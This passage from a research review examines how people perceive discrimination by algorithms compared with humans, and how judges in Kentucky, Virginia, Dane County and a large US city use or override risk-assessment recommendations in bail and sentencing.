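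Learning that the programmers were sexist therefore removed the algorithm's advantage over the human. People seem to judge an algorithm more leniently than a human only while they know nothing bad about its makers. The difference between the human and the unexplained algorithm was not significant among the first 480 people, so the researchers again recruited a second round of participants. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been reacting to the unpleasant company rather than to the algorithm.

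To avoid that problem, another study described the algorithm either as a humanlike judge with its own tastes or as a mathematical tool. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, which cancelled out the effect. That may be right, but they had predicted that the humanlike description would increase outrage. The result therefore weakens the evidence that perceived prejudice causes the difference in outrage.

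### Whether the company escapes blame

If people blame an algorithm less, a company might use one to avoid criticism, but results on whether this works are mixed. One study measured participants' outrage at a company, AeonTech, before and after they learned that it had discriminated against applicants. Outrage started at 24 when the company screened applicants with an algorithm and at 11 when a person did the screening, because people disliked the use of an algorithm for this job. News of the discrimination then raised outrage by 41 points with the algorithm and 49 with the person, so the company still ended up facing at least as much outrage when it used the algorithm.

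When participants compared two companies that discriminated, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60). They also gave a company less credit for favouring women if an algorithm was responsible (42 against 51), which fits the idea that people reward and punish motives.

The liability question was narrow, so the result may be less serious than it looks. Participants read that women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under the US Civil Rights Act, and that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice. Someone who thinks an algorithm has no intentions could reasonably conclude that the evidence was weaker and still want the company to compensate the women.

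Bigman and colleagues also surveyed employees of five Norwegian technology firms. Among the 155 whose answers they analysed, outrage was 6.16 out of 7 when an algorithm discriminated and 6.60 when a human did. The gap was wider among people who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain it. For an overseer, the wish to fix the problem matters more than anger about it, and the survey found no significant difference between the two cases in how strongly employees wanted the company to remove the program or person responsible, apologise, investigate, or hire more women. However, a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

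### Why people suspect algorithms less

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) studied a more ambiguous situation, in which decisions produce gender or racial disparities that may or may not be discriminatory. People were less likely to call such decisions biased when an algorithm made them. Bonezzi and Ostinelli attribute this to a belief that algorithms ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone. This belief is very close to perceived objectivity, and it is a poor guide to bias, since the Amazon program was biased even though it penalised the same words on every résumé.

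They also found that people became less willing to act against the potentially discriminatory outcome and more inclined to endorse the stereotypes behind it. The greater endorsement of stereotypes makes sense if people assume that the process was fair, because they then need another explanation for the disparity, and a real difference between the groups is the obvious one. Bigman and colleagues found no sign of such an effect on stereotypes when they asked whether men are statistically better than women at maths. Average agreement was 20 out of 100 whether an algorithm or a person had discriminated. But their participants already knew that the ratings were unfair to women, so they didn't need another explanation for the disparity.

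Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, report seven studies in which people likewise assumed that algorithms discriminate less than humans. They attribute this assumption to beliefs that algorithms are more accurate and less emotional. People who expected discrimination against themselves were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them, much like the women who avoided male evaluators in Pethig and Kroenung's experiments.

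### When people judge the algorithm more harshly

Other experiments have found the reverse. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with a prediction of whether each would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had. After each prediction, they learned whether the applicant had repaid.

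The predictor wrongly turned down four of the eight applicants who would have repaid. In the unbiased version, these were two men and two women. In the biased version, all four were women, so the measure of bias, the error rate among applicants who would have repaid, was 100% for women and 0% for men.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst by about a third of a standard deviation, although the predictions were identical. They were also less willing to let it decide real loans, by about half a standard deviation. They gave the two labels similar ratings until the first mistake. After biased mistakes, ratings of fairness, accuracy and trust fell more for the model than for the analyst. The differences were smaller and not statistically significant when the mistakes were unbiased.

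People complained of unfairness in 24% of the comments that the researchers classified about the model, compared with 9% for the analyst. Two participants who had watched the analyst reject every creditworthy woman called the analyst fair. The experiment had only about 45 people in each of its four groups, too few to establish that bias widened the gap. The evidence that people judged the model more harshly overall is stronger.

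Some studies have also not found the belief that algorithms are less prejudiced. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 participants. People thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. Bigman is also an author of the eight studies that found the opposite. A poster is weak evidence compared with a long series of studies with published data, but four studies are too many to dismiss as a fluke.

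Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) question whether people think of AI as socially neutral in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*. According to *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers asked 459 American adults, in equal numbers from four racial and ethnic groups, which group they associated with each of six technologies, including AI, chatbots and self-driving cars. On average, participants chose White for 72% of the technologies.

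Because a list of races can itself prompt people to pick one, the 465 participants in a second study answered in their own words. They named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were White, or just over half of all answers. The pattern did not depend on the participant's own race.

This finding does not show that people distrust AI, since those who associated it with Whiteness tended to trust its recommendations more. Dolan notes that in many American studies, people judged White speakers to be more objective than others who delivered the same message. AI might therefore seem objective partly because of a racial stereotype, rather than because people believe machines are free of human prejudice. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz plan to investigate this open question in a project described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment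 Outcomes*.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict arises because Bigman and colleagues asked mostly about motives and anger, while Mok and colleagues asked about fairness, accuracy and trust. People can consistently think that a program bears women no ill will and that it is still a bad way to choose staff. In the AeonTech study that measured outrage at the company, participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the specialist (62 against 69). They also thought it less acceptable for the algorithm to screen résumés (57 against 73), and they rated the company's hiring process as about equally unfair in both cases.

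Participants also learned of the bias in different ways. Those who read about AeonTech received a summary, whereas the loan participants watched the errors occur. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) suggests that this difference matters. In three experiments, a total of 769 people saw a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces. They generally did not suspect racial bias when the training data were unrepresentative, but they did when the system performed visibly worse for one race. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier finding that people lose faith in an algorithm after watching it fail.

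People's judgments may also depend on which human the algorithm is compared with. A specialist who systematically marks down women is easy to imagine as a sexist, so almost any algorithm looks better by comparison. People may see a credit analyst who gets some loans wrong as just someone doing a difficult job. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these explanations matters most.

The ambiguous disparities that Bonezzi and Ostinelli studied are probably the closest match to what a working overseer sees. She rarely has an audit showing that the tool discriminates, and she often doesn't learn which of its predictions were wrong. She may notice only that one group keeps getting lower scores, and in that situation people gave algorithms the benefit of the doubt.

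### People on the receiving end

People harmed by a biased decision have the strongest reason to challenge it, but they do not all react alike. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that members of stigmatised groups were also less likely to suspect an algorithm of bias than a human. In Bigman and colleagues' large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, while the effect among women was smaller and only borderline significant.

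The explanation people receive for a biased outcome also affects their reaction. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, varied this in three experiments where an algorithm put the participants' own group at a disadvantage:

| Participants and setting | Explanation for the bias | Rating of the organisation out of 7, with the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 African Americans, face recognition at a hospital | Unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
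| 380 African Americans, car insurance prices | Use of proxies, meaning traits that correlate with race | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women, online courses offered by a university | A statistical rule based on past facts about the group | 4.66 | 4.11 |

The hospital figures measure willingness to recommend it, and the others measure general attitude. People were more hostile when the bias was explained by unrepresentative data or proxies, and less hostile when it was explained by a statistical rule. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that people object when an algorithm seems to sort individuals into social categories as a prejudiced human would, whereas a statistical rule seems factual. These results are fairly direct evidence that an objective-sounding reason can soften the response to a biased outcome, even among the people it harms. A statistical rule can still do just as much damage to a woman who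 does not fit the average.

In the experiments with unrepresentative data and proxies, as in the study of sexist programmers, a link to human prejudice made the algorithm look worse. But Sarial-Abi and Giannetti never compared the algorithm with a human decision maker, so their results cannot show that humanlike sorting removes an advantage that algorithms would otherwise have.

Explanations can also affect whether people contest a decision. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation.

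Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, on a seven-point scale. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The feeling that the court had treated them with respect accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and seems to have mattered more than any belief in the machine's neutrality.

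Every participant imagined an AI-assisted ruling, so the study cannot show whether people would appeal more or less often if a judge ruled alone. The study also did not include a biased ruling. An explanation that reveals a bias might well encourage people to appeal, but one that only reassures them could discourage those with good grounds, and an appeal may be their only chance to get the error corrected.

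## Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Most participants in these experiments judged invented cases and had little to lose from a bad decision. Bail judges in Kentucky, by contrast, decide whether real defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In 2011, the state changed the advice these judges received without changing the score behind it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to measure how much a recommendation itself, apart from the score, influences judges' decisions.

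### The score and the 2011 law

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer interviews him, calculates a risk score and describes the case to a judge by telephone. The judge decides within a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call, and no prosecutor reviews the charges first. The judge can release him without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail, or set an amount he must post to leave. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so he can't pay a company to post it for him. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who could not pay the $7,500 bail that a Kentucky judge set in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

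The score Albright studied came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. Kentucky's pretrial agency built the checklist from the state's court records to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial.

| Points | Fact about the defendant |
|---|---|
| 7 | New charge while another case is pending |
| 3 | Past conviction for felony escape |
| 2 each | No verified local address for the past year; a missed court date in a criminal case; past misdemeanour convictions; history of drug or alcohol abuse |
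| 1 each | No verified means of support; current charge is a serious felony; a missed court date for a traffic crime; past felony convictions; past violent convictions; on probation or parole for a felony |

A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the total.

House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk." The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, but did not change how the score was calculated.

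The legislature asked for much more leniency than judges had shown. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32%. A recommendation that matched their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

When a court adopts a risk tool, judges usually receive a new prediction and a new recommendation together. If their decisions then change, they may have learned something about the defendants or may be following the recommendation. In Kentucky the prediction was already available, so new information is a less likely explanation.

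Albright analysed more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, since that change could have altered the mix of defendants. She first used high-risk cases, which never received a recommendation, to estimate what would have happened without one. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

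High-risk defendants differ from most of the others in many ways, so Albright also looked at cases close to the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points received a recommendation and one with 14 did not, although their predicted risk was nearly the same. But the judge also heard a different label for each, and defendants just above the line more often had a past felony conviction (about 60%, against 40% just below it). Both differences existed before the law. Albright therefore measured the jump in lenient bail at the cut-off after the law and subtracted the jump that was already there:

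12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

This could still include some effect of new information, because some judges may not have heard the risk level while it was optional. To estimate how many, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label had the same effect whenever a judge heard it, judges were using it in 7.9 / 9.9, or 80%, of cases before the law. The other 20% could have added up to a fifth of the label's effect to the 6.2 points. That effect is at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points at the upper cut-off, which gives a range for the recommendation alone:

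lower limit: 6.2 − (0.20 × 8.1) ≈ 4.6 points
upper limit: 6.2 − (0.20 × 0) = 6.2 points

Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with 14 points, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 30 to 40% for these marginal cases. The range is less certain than it looks because it leaves out sampling error and uses less than three months of data from before the law.

A simpler check, of defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero, supports the result. Judges hardly needed a formula to see that these defendants were low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

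### A defendant with 13 points

Suppose a man is arrested while another case is pending, which counts for 7 points. He also has a past misdemeanour conviction, a missed court date and a history of drug abuse. These count for 2 points each, bringing his total to 13, and the law recommends lenient bail for him. If he also had no verified means of support, his total would be 14 and the law would make no recommendation.

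Before the law, about 18 of every 100 defendants with 13 points received lenient bail. Albright estimated in her first comparison that the law raised this number to about 28. In a stricter comparison, she attributed 5 or 6 of the extra 10 to the recommendation itself. Judges still overrode the recommendation for about 72 of the 100, so a recommendation can have a clear effect on decisions even when judges reject it most of the time.

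### How much changed, and for how long

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) had already studied the same law by following bail and release rates over time. It found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released before trial. Both changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low and moderate risk defendants rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

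The 4-point rise in releases is compatible with Albright's 15-point rise in lenient bail, because some defendants who no longer had to post money could have afforded it anyway.

Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025), a separate study of a Kentucky programme that released low-level arrestees automatically, found that total time in detention fell by 43% and missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. The rise in new arrests was not statistically significant. Whether judges who followed the 2011 recommendation relied on it too much therefore depends partly on how many missed hearings one would accept to keep people out of jail.

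### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation starts from the fact that people can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a new crime, but not when the judge detains someone needlessly. Kentucky's judges are elected, which gives them a further reason to avoid the visible mistake.

In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs to herself and chooses the lower:

cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct
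cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of detaining him

For example, suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the judge counts the blame for it as a loss of 100 units, so her expected loss from lenient bail is 20. Money bail has a 60% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which she counts as a loss of 25 units, so her expected loss is 15 and she chooses money bail. Then the legislature recommends lenient bail and takes on some of the responsibility, which reduces the blame to 70. Her expected loss from lenient bail is now 14, so she switches to it, although she thinks the defendant is as risky as before.

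After the law, lenient bail became more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed at the same level for high-risk ones. The model predicts this pattern if recommendations reduce blame, whereas it predicts no change if they only convey information, because judges already had the risk levels.

The same reasoning explains the danger of ignoring a high score, as in Surden's scenario. Albright gives the real example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote.

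This explanation is more troubling than misplaced trust when the tool is biased, because a judge trained to recognise the bias would still have an incentive to follow the tool.

The evidence that judges wanted to avoid blame is indirect, though, because Albright did not measure how much criticism they expected or received. In a survey by Ozer and colleagues, respondents did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm, but elected legislators also backed Kentucky's recommendation, and they may be easier to blame than software.

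### Whether the recommendation seemed objective

Risk assessments can also give bail decisions what The Intercept (2020) calls "the veneer of a more scientific approach". Perhaps judges followed the recommendation because it seemed to come from data rather than opinion. The score's apparent objectivity can't explain the change alone, because judges had the same score before the law. But the law may have made the recommendation seem objective too. A judge who already took "moderate risk" as a neutral fact might have begun to see "release him without bail" the same way, even though politicians had chosen the cut-off.

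Albright's test rules out new information as the full explanation, but it can't show whether judges followed the recommendation to avoid blame or because it seemed objective. Either motive would increase lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and leave high-risk cases unchanged. The test also can't exclude respect for the legislature or reluctance to give the reason required for an override. A more recent abstract by Albright attributes the effect to "preferences as well as predictions", which fits several of these explanations. The court records do not show what judges thought of the recommendation or what the officer told them on the telephone.

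Older research gives some reason to doubt that deference requires a machine's reputation for objectivity. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which used mistakes people had made in calculating the recommended sentences. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommendation was mistakenly high and shorter ones when it was mistakenly low. They were deferring to faulty outputs that no sophisticated algorithm had produced, although a written formula can look impersonal too. A better test would give judges the same recommendation, described to some as the legislature's policy and to others as the tool's conclusion, and ask them how neutral they thought it was.

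### Different results for Black and white defendants

In an earlier version of her paper, Albright (2024) also examined whether the recommendation helped Black and white defendants equally. She measured bias in the judges' decisions as the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score, which does not test whether the score itself was fair. Before the law took effect, judges treated the two groups similarly. The recommendation then raised lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap by about 8 points.

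Black defendants also had higher scores on average (6.4 versus 5.3), mainly because of missed court dates and past convictions. If judges had granted lenient bail whenever it was recommended and set money bail for everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Complete deference would therefore have produced a smaller disparity than the judges' selective use of the recommendations, contrary to what critics of automated scores usually fear.

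Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose between judges, rather than from prejudiced judges following the recommendation selectively. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for defendants of all races. A share 10 points higher was associated with a response about 4 points smaller.

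Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect less political cover for lenient decisions. That would fit her explanation, but she has no direct evidence for it. The link between judges' caseloads and their responses also lost statistical significance after controlling for whether the county was rural. Stevenson likewise found no remaining effect of the law on racial disparities after allowing for different trends across the state's courts.

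The April 2025 version of Albright's paper drops the racial analysis, and the more recent abstract does not mention it. Omitting the racial result does not withdraw it, but the result now has weaker standing than the main finding, which Albright has kept while lowering her estimate from 50% to 30–40%.

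## When judges override risk scores in Virginia, Dane County and a large US city

Kentucky's judges overrode most of the recommendations they received for defendants near the cut-off. An override only helps if the judge knows or values something that the formula leaves out. Otherwise she may replace the tool's mistake with her own. Researchers who closely examined overrides in Virginia; Dane County, Wisconsin; and a large mid-Atlantic city found that judges often departed from the tool, with very different results in each place.

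### Virginia's sentencing tool

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a risk assessment tool to select them. From July 2002, courts across the state used it for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and whose guideline sentence was jail or prison. The tool used their criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status to predict whether they would be convicted of another felony within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine points for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult.

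If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the judge's form had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation for someone facing jail, and probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison. The ordinary guideline sentence was still allowed, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without giving a written reason.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but systematically departed from it. Their earlier working paper (2019) reports that judges followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion and diverted 16% of defendants without one. Since the defendants without a recommendation had higher scores, the difference between the two rates overstates the recommendation's effect. A fairer test compares otherwise similar defendants just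 below and just above the cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

To find out who benefited from judges' discretion, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in their *Online Appendix*, compared defendants who had the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. Converted to percentages, their estimates are:

| Trait | Difference in sentence length |
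|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Most of these differences fit the idea that judges were showing mercy. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less responsible for their actions. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves another chance, so a judge who overrides a score doesn't necessarily distrust it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may also sympathise with people who steal because they are poor, or hesitate to separate mothers from their children. Some of this mercy may have come from prosecutors, since most felony cases end in guilty pleas and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence.

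The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to justify. The researchers built a second prediction of reoffending that used race along with the criminal record, and controlling for it did not change the difference in sentence length. A higher risk of reoffending than their scores implied therefore doesn't seem to explain the longer sentences. Facts missing from the records could still explain part of the difference.

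### What the Virginia tool changed

The state had wanted fewer nonviolent offenders behind bars, but the share who went to jail or prison stayed the same. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The tool never recommended harsher treatment for anyone in this group, but judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a bad sign. If the scores gave judges useful new information, this shift should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable fall in new convictions.

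A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the maximum guideline sentence, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after courts adopted it. Several judges told the researchers that they felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score. The same protection from blame may have influenced Kentucky's judges.

To measure the tool's effect on racial disparity, Stevenson and Doleac compared how the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants changed among those eligible for the tool and those who were not. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low-risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence, so the tool could easily have widened the gap. Statewide, the researchers found no detectable change, though they could not rule out a 12% rise in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the half of judges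 who seemed to respond most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because of the scores and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-risk white defendants than with high-risk Black defendants. The researchers call this a red flag, but they are reluctant to generalise from these judges, who may be unusual in other ways.

The tool's influence also faded, which is the opposite of what one would expect if judges had gradually stopped using their own judgment. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and mostly too small to distinguish from zero afterwards. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% early on to 35–40% by 2017.

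The judges may have found the tool unhelpful. Between a defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the tool scores the reoffender higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers built a more complex model, but it reached just 59%. In a survey of Virginia judges, only half said they always or almost always considered the score, and one told interviewers, "I also don't go to psychics." *Judging Risk* also finds that judges vary widely in how they use risk assessment in sentencing and are divided in their attitudes toward it.

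### The Dane County trial

Dane County's judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that many American courts use before trial. It scores an arrested person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes or no for the risk of a new violent crime. Its nine inputs cover age and criminal history but not race or gender. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person in return for a signed promise to come back.

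In the trial, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's job, family and ties to the area. The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year, so the full results may differ.

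Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups:

| | Judge not shown the recommendation | Judge shown the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
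| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cases in which the judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but the table shows that the judge agreed with the tool about as often without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the judge would have made most of the same decisions anyway.

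The effect on the overall use of cash bail was even smaller, because two changes almost cancelled out. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it more often after seeing the recommendation (52% of cases against 43%). When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail less often after seeing the recommendation (11% against 15%).

### Why the error rate did not fall

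The recommendation could have improved decisions while changing only a few, if most of the changes were corrections. With only two choices, every switch either fixes an error or creates one. If the recommendation changes 6 decisions in 100, and 3 of those changes fix errors while 3 create them, the judge has followed the tool more often without becoming more accurate.

Counting the errors is difficult because nobody knows what people who had to pay cash bail would have done with a signature bond. The random assignment gets around this. A false positive, in this trial, is a person who had to pay cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble with a signature bond. As a share of all cases:

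false positives = (everyone who would stay out of trouble with a signature bond) − (people who got one and did stay out of trouble)

Nobody can observe the first term, but it should be about the same in both groups, because only the case number decided which group a person was in. Subtracting one group from the other therefore cancels it out.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the recommendation and 53.1% with it, so false positives were about 0.7 points lower with it. False negatives, people who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime, fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. Together the two kinds of error fell by less than 2 points, which could easily happen by chance with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant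 effect on errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The tool would probably have done worse than the judge if it had made the decisions alone. It never did, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had. Even the best results included more false positives than the judge's decisions. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. New violent crimes followed only about 5% of cases, so requiring cash bail in more than a third of cases will affect many people who pose no such danger.

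This harshness is partly a policy choice. The formula that produces the recommendation also reflects the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, and with a different setting it would have recommended cash bail less often. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. The judge also had information about each person that the formula did not use.

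Imai and colleagues found that the tool's recommendation had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, but they report tentative signs that it widened a gap between men and women. It seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and harsher for high-risk men. Gender is not among the tool's inputs, so the pattern, if real, came from how the judge used the scores. The finding rests on only 400 cases involving women and may not hold in the full data.

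The trial may also understate the tool's influence, because the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. After a few months of reading printouts, the judge may have learned what the tool tends to recommend and applied that knowledge to cases without one.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm in a large city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined overrides in a city where judges had used a risk tool for years. NBER's 2024 summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, gives the period as October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

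These overrides may only mean that the judges wanted to release more people than the tool recommended. To avoid treating leniency as a mistake, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant missing court or being arrested for a new crime.

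But judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, who therefore had no chance to misbehave. The researchers could estimate how these defendants would have behaved if released because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge saw a similar mix of people, but some judges released more of them than others.

For example, suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%. Extending that trend to 100% gives 14%, the estimated misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. If the judge in question saw misconduct in 17% of the people she released, her overrides added 3 percentage points. The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges, which nobody can check directly. The researchers tried other ways of extending it and got similar results.

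On average, judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. In the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper, Angelova and colleagues report that the 10% of judges who did better than the algorithm made overrides that were fairer as well as more accurate.

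This is compatible with the Dane County results, where the tool did worse than the judge, because a tool can be good at ranking people by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. The Dane County comparison included the tool's strict cut-off, whereas Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's.

Because arrests depend partly on where police patrol, a judge who adjusts for this will look less accurate than a tool that predicts arrests. But the main results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so patrol patterns are unlikely to explain all of the judges' poor performance.

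### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others when defendants had similar scores and records. They were also similar in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The gap between the better and weaker judges seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly, and too little to aggravating factors that predict it well. They also relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often required treatment for addiction or counselling.

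Unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, these judges released fewer of their other defendants. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to NBER's summary. The better judges' decisions hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they considered when deciding on money bail. The weaker judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones emphasised mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. This is worrying evidence about why judges make bad overrides, although their survey answers may not match what they do in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covered only 62 judges, so the top 10% amounts to about six people.

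### Elections and poor defendants

Judges follow recommendations to detain more often just before judicial elections, but *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that their decisions return to normal soon after the vote and that misconduct hardly changes. Judges are unlikely to see the algorithm as more neutral before every election and less neutral after it, so fear of criticism better explains the extra deference.

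An experiment with real judges and hypothetical cases suggests that the effect of a score can also depend on whom it describes. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan found that risk information led judges to sentence relatively poor defendants more harshly, but not affluent ones, as summarised in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*. If the judges had deferred to the information just because it seemed objective, their sentences for both groups should have changed. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the information may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people, which would be a form of selective adherence. Judges may be more careful with real people, and the experiment doesn't show how often risk information has this effect in court.

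### Whether judges rely on the tools too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the research so far should calm fears about automation bias in public decisions, a danger that legal scholars such as Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich have written about. They find that risk tools have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and no sign that judges use the tools as a substitute for thinking. In one laboratory experiment they cite, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They also cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with small reductions in detention, although more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

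Their conclusion fits the courts studied here, but frequent overrides do not prove that judges check the advice carefully. A judge could reject half the recommendations out of mercy and accept the rest without thinking.

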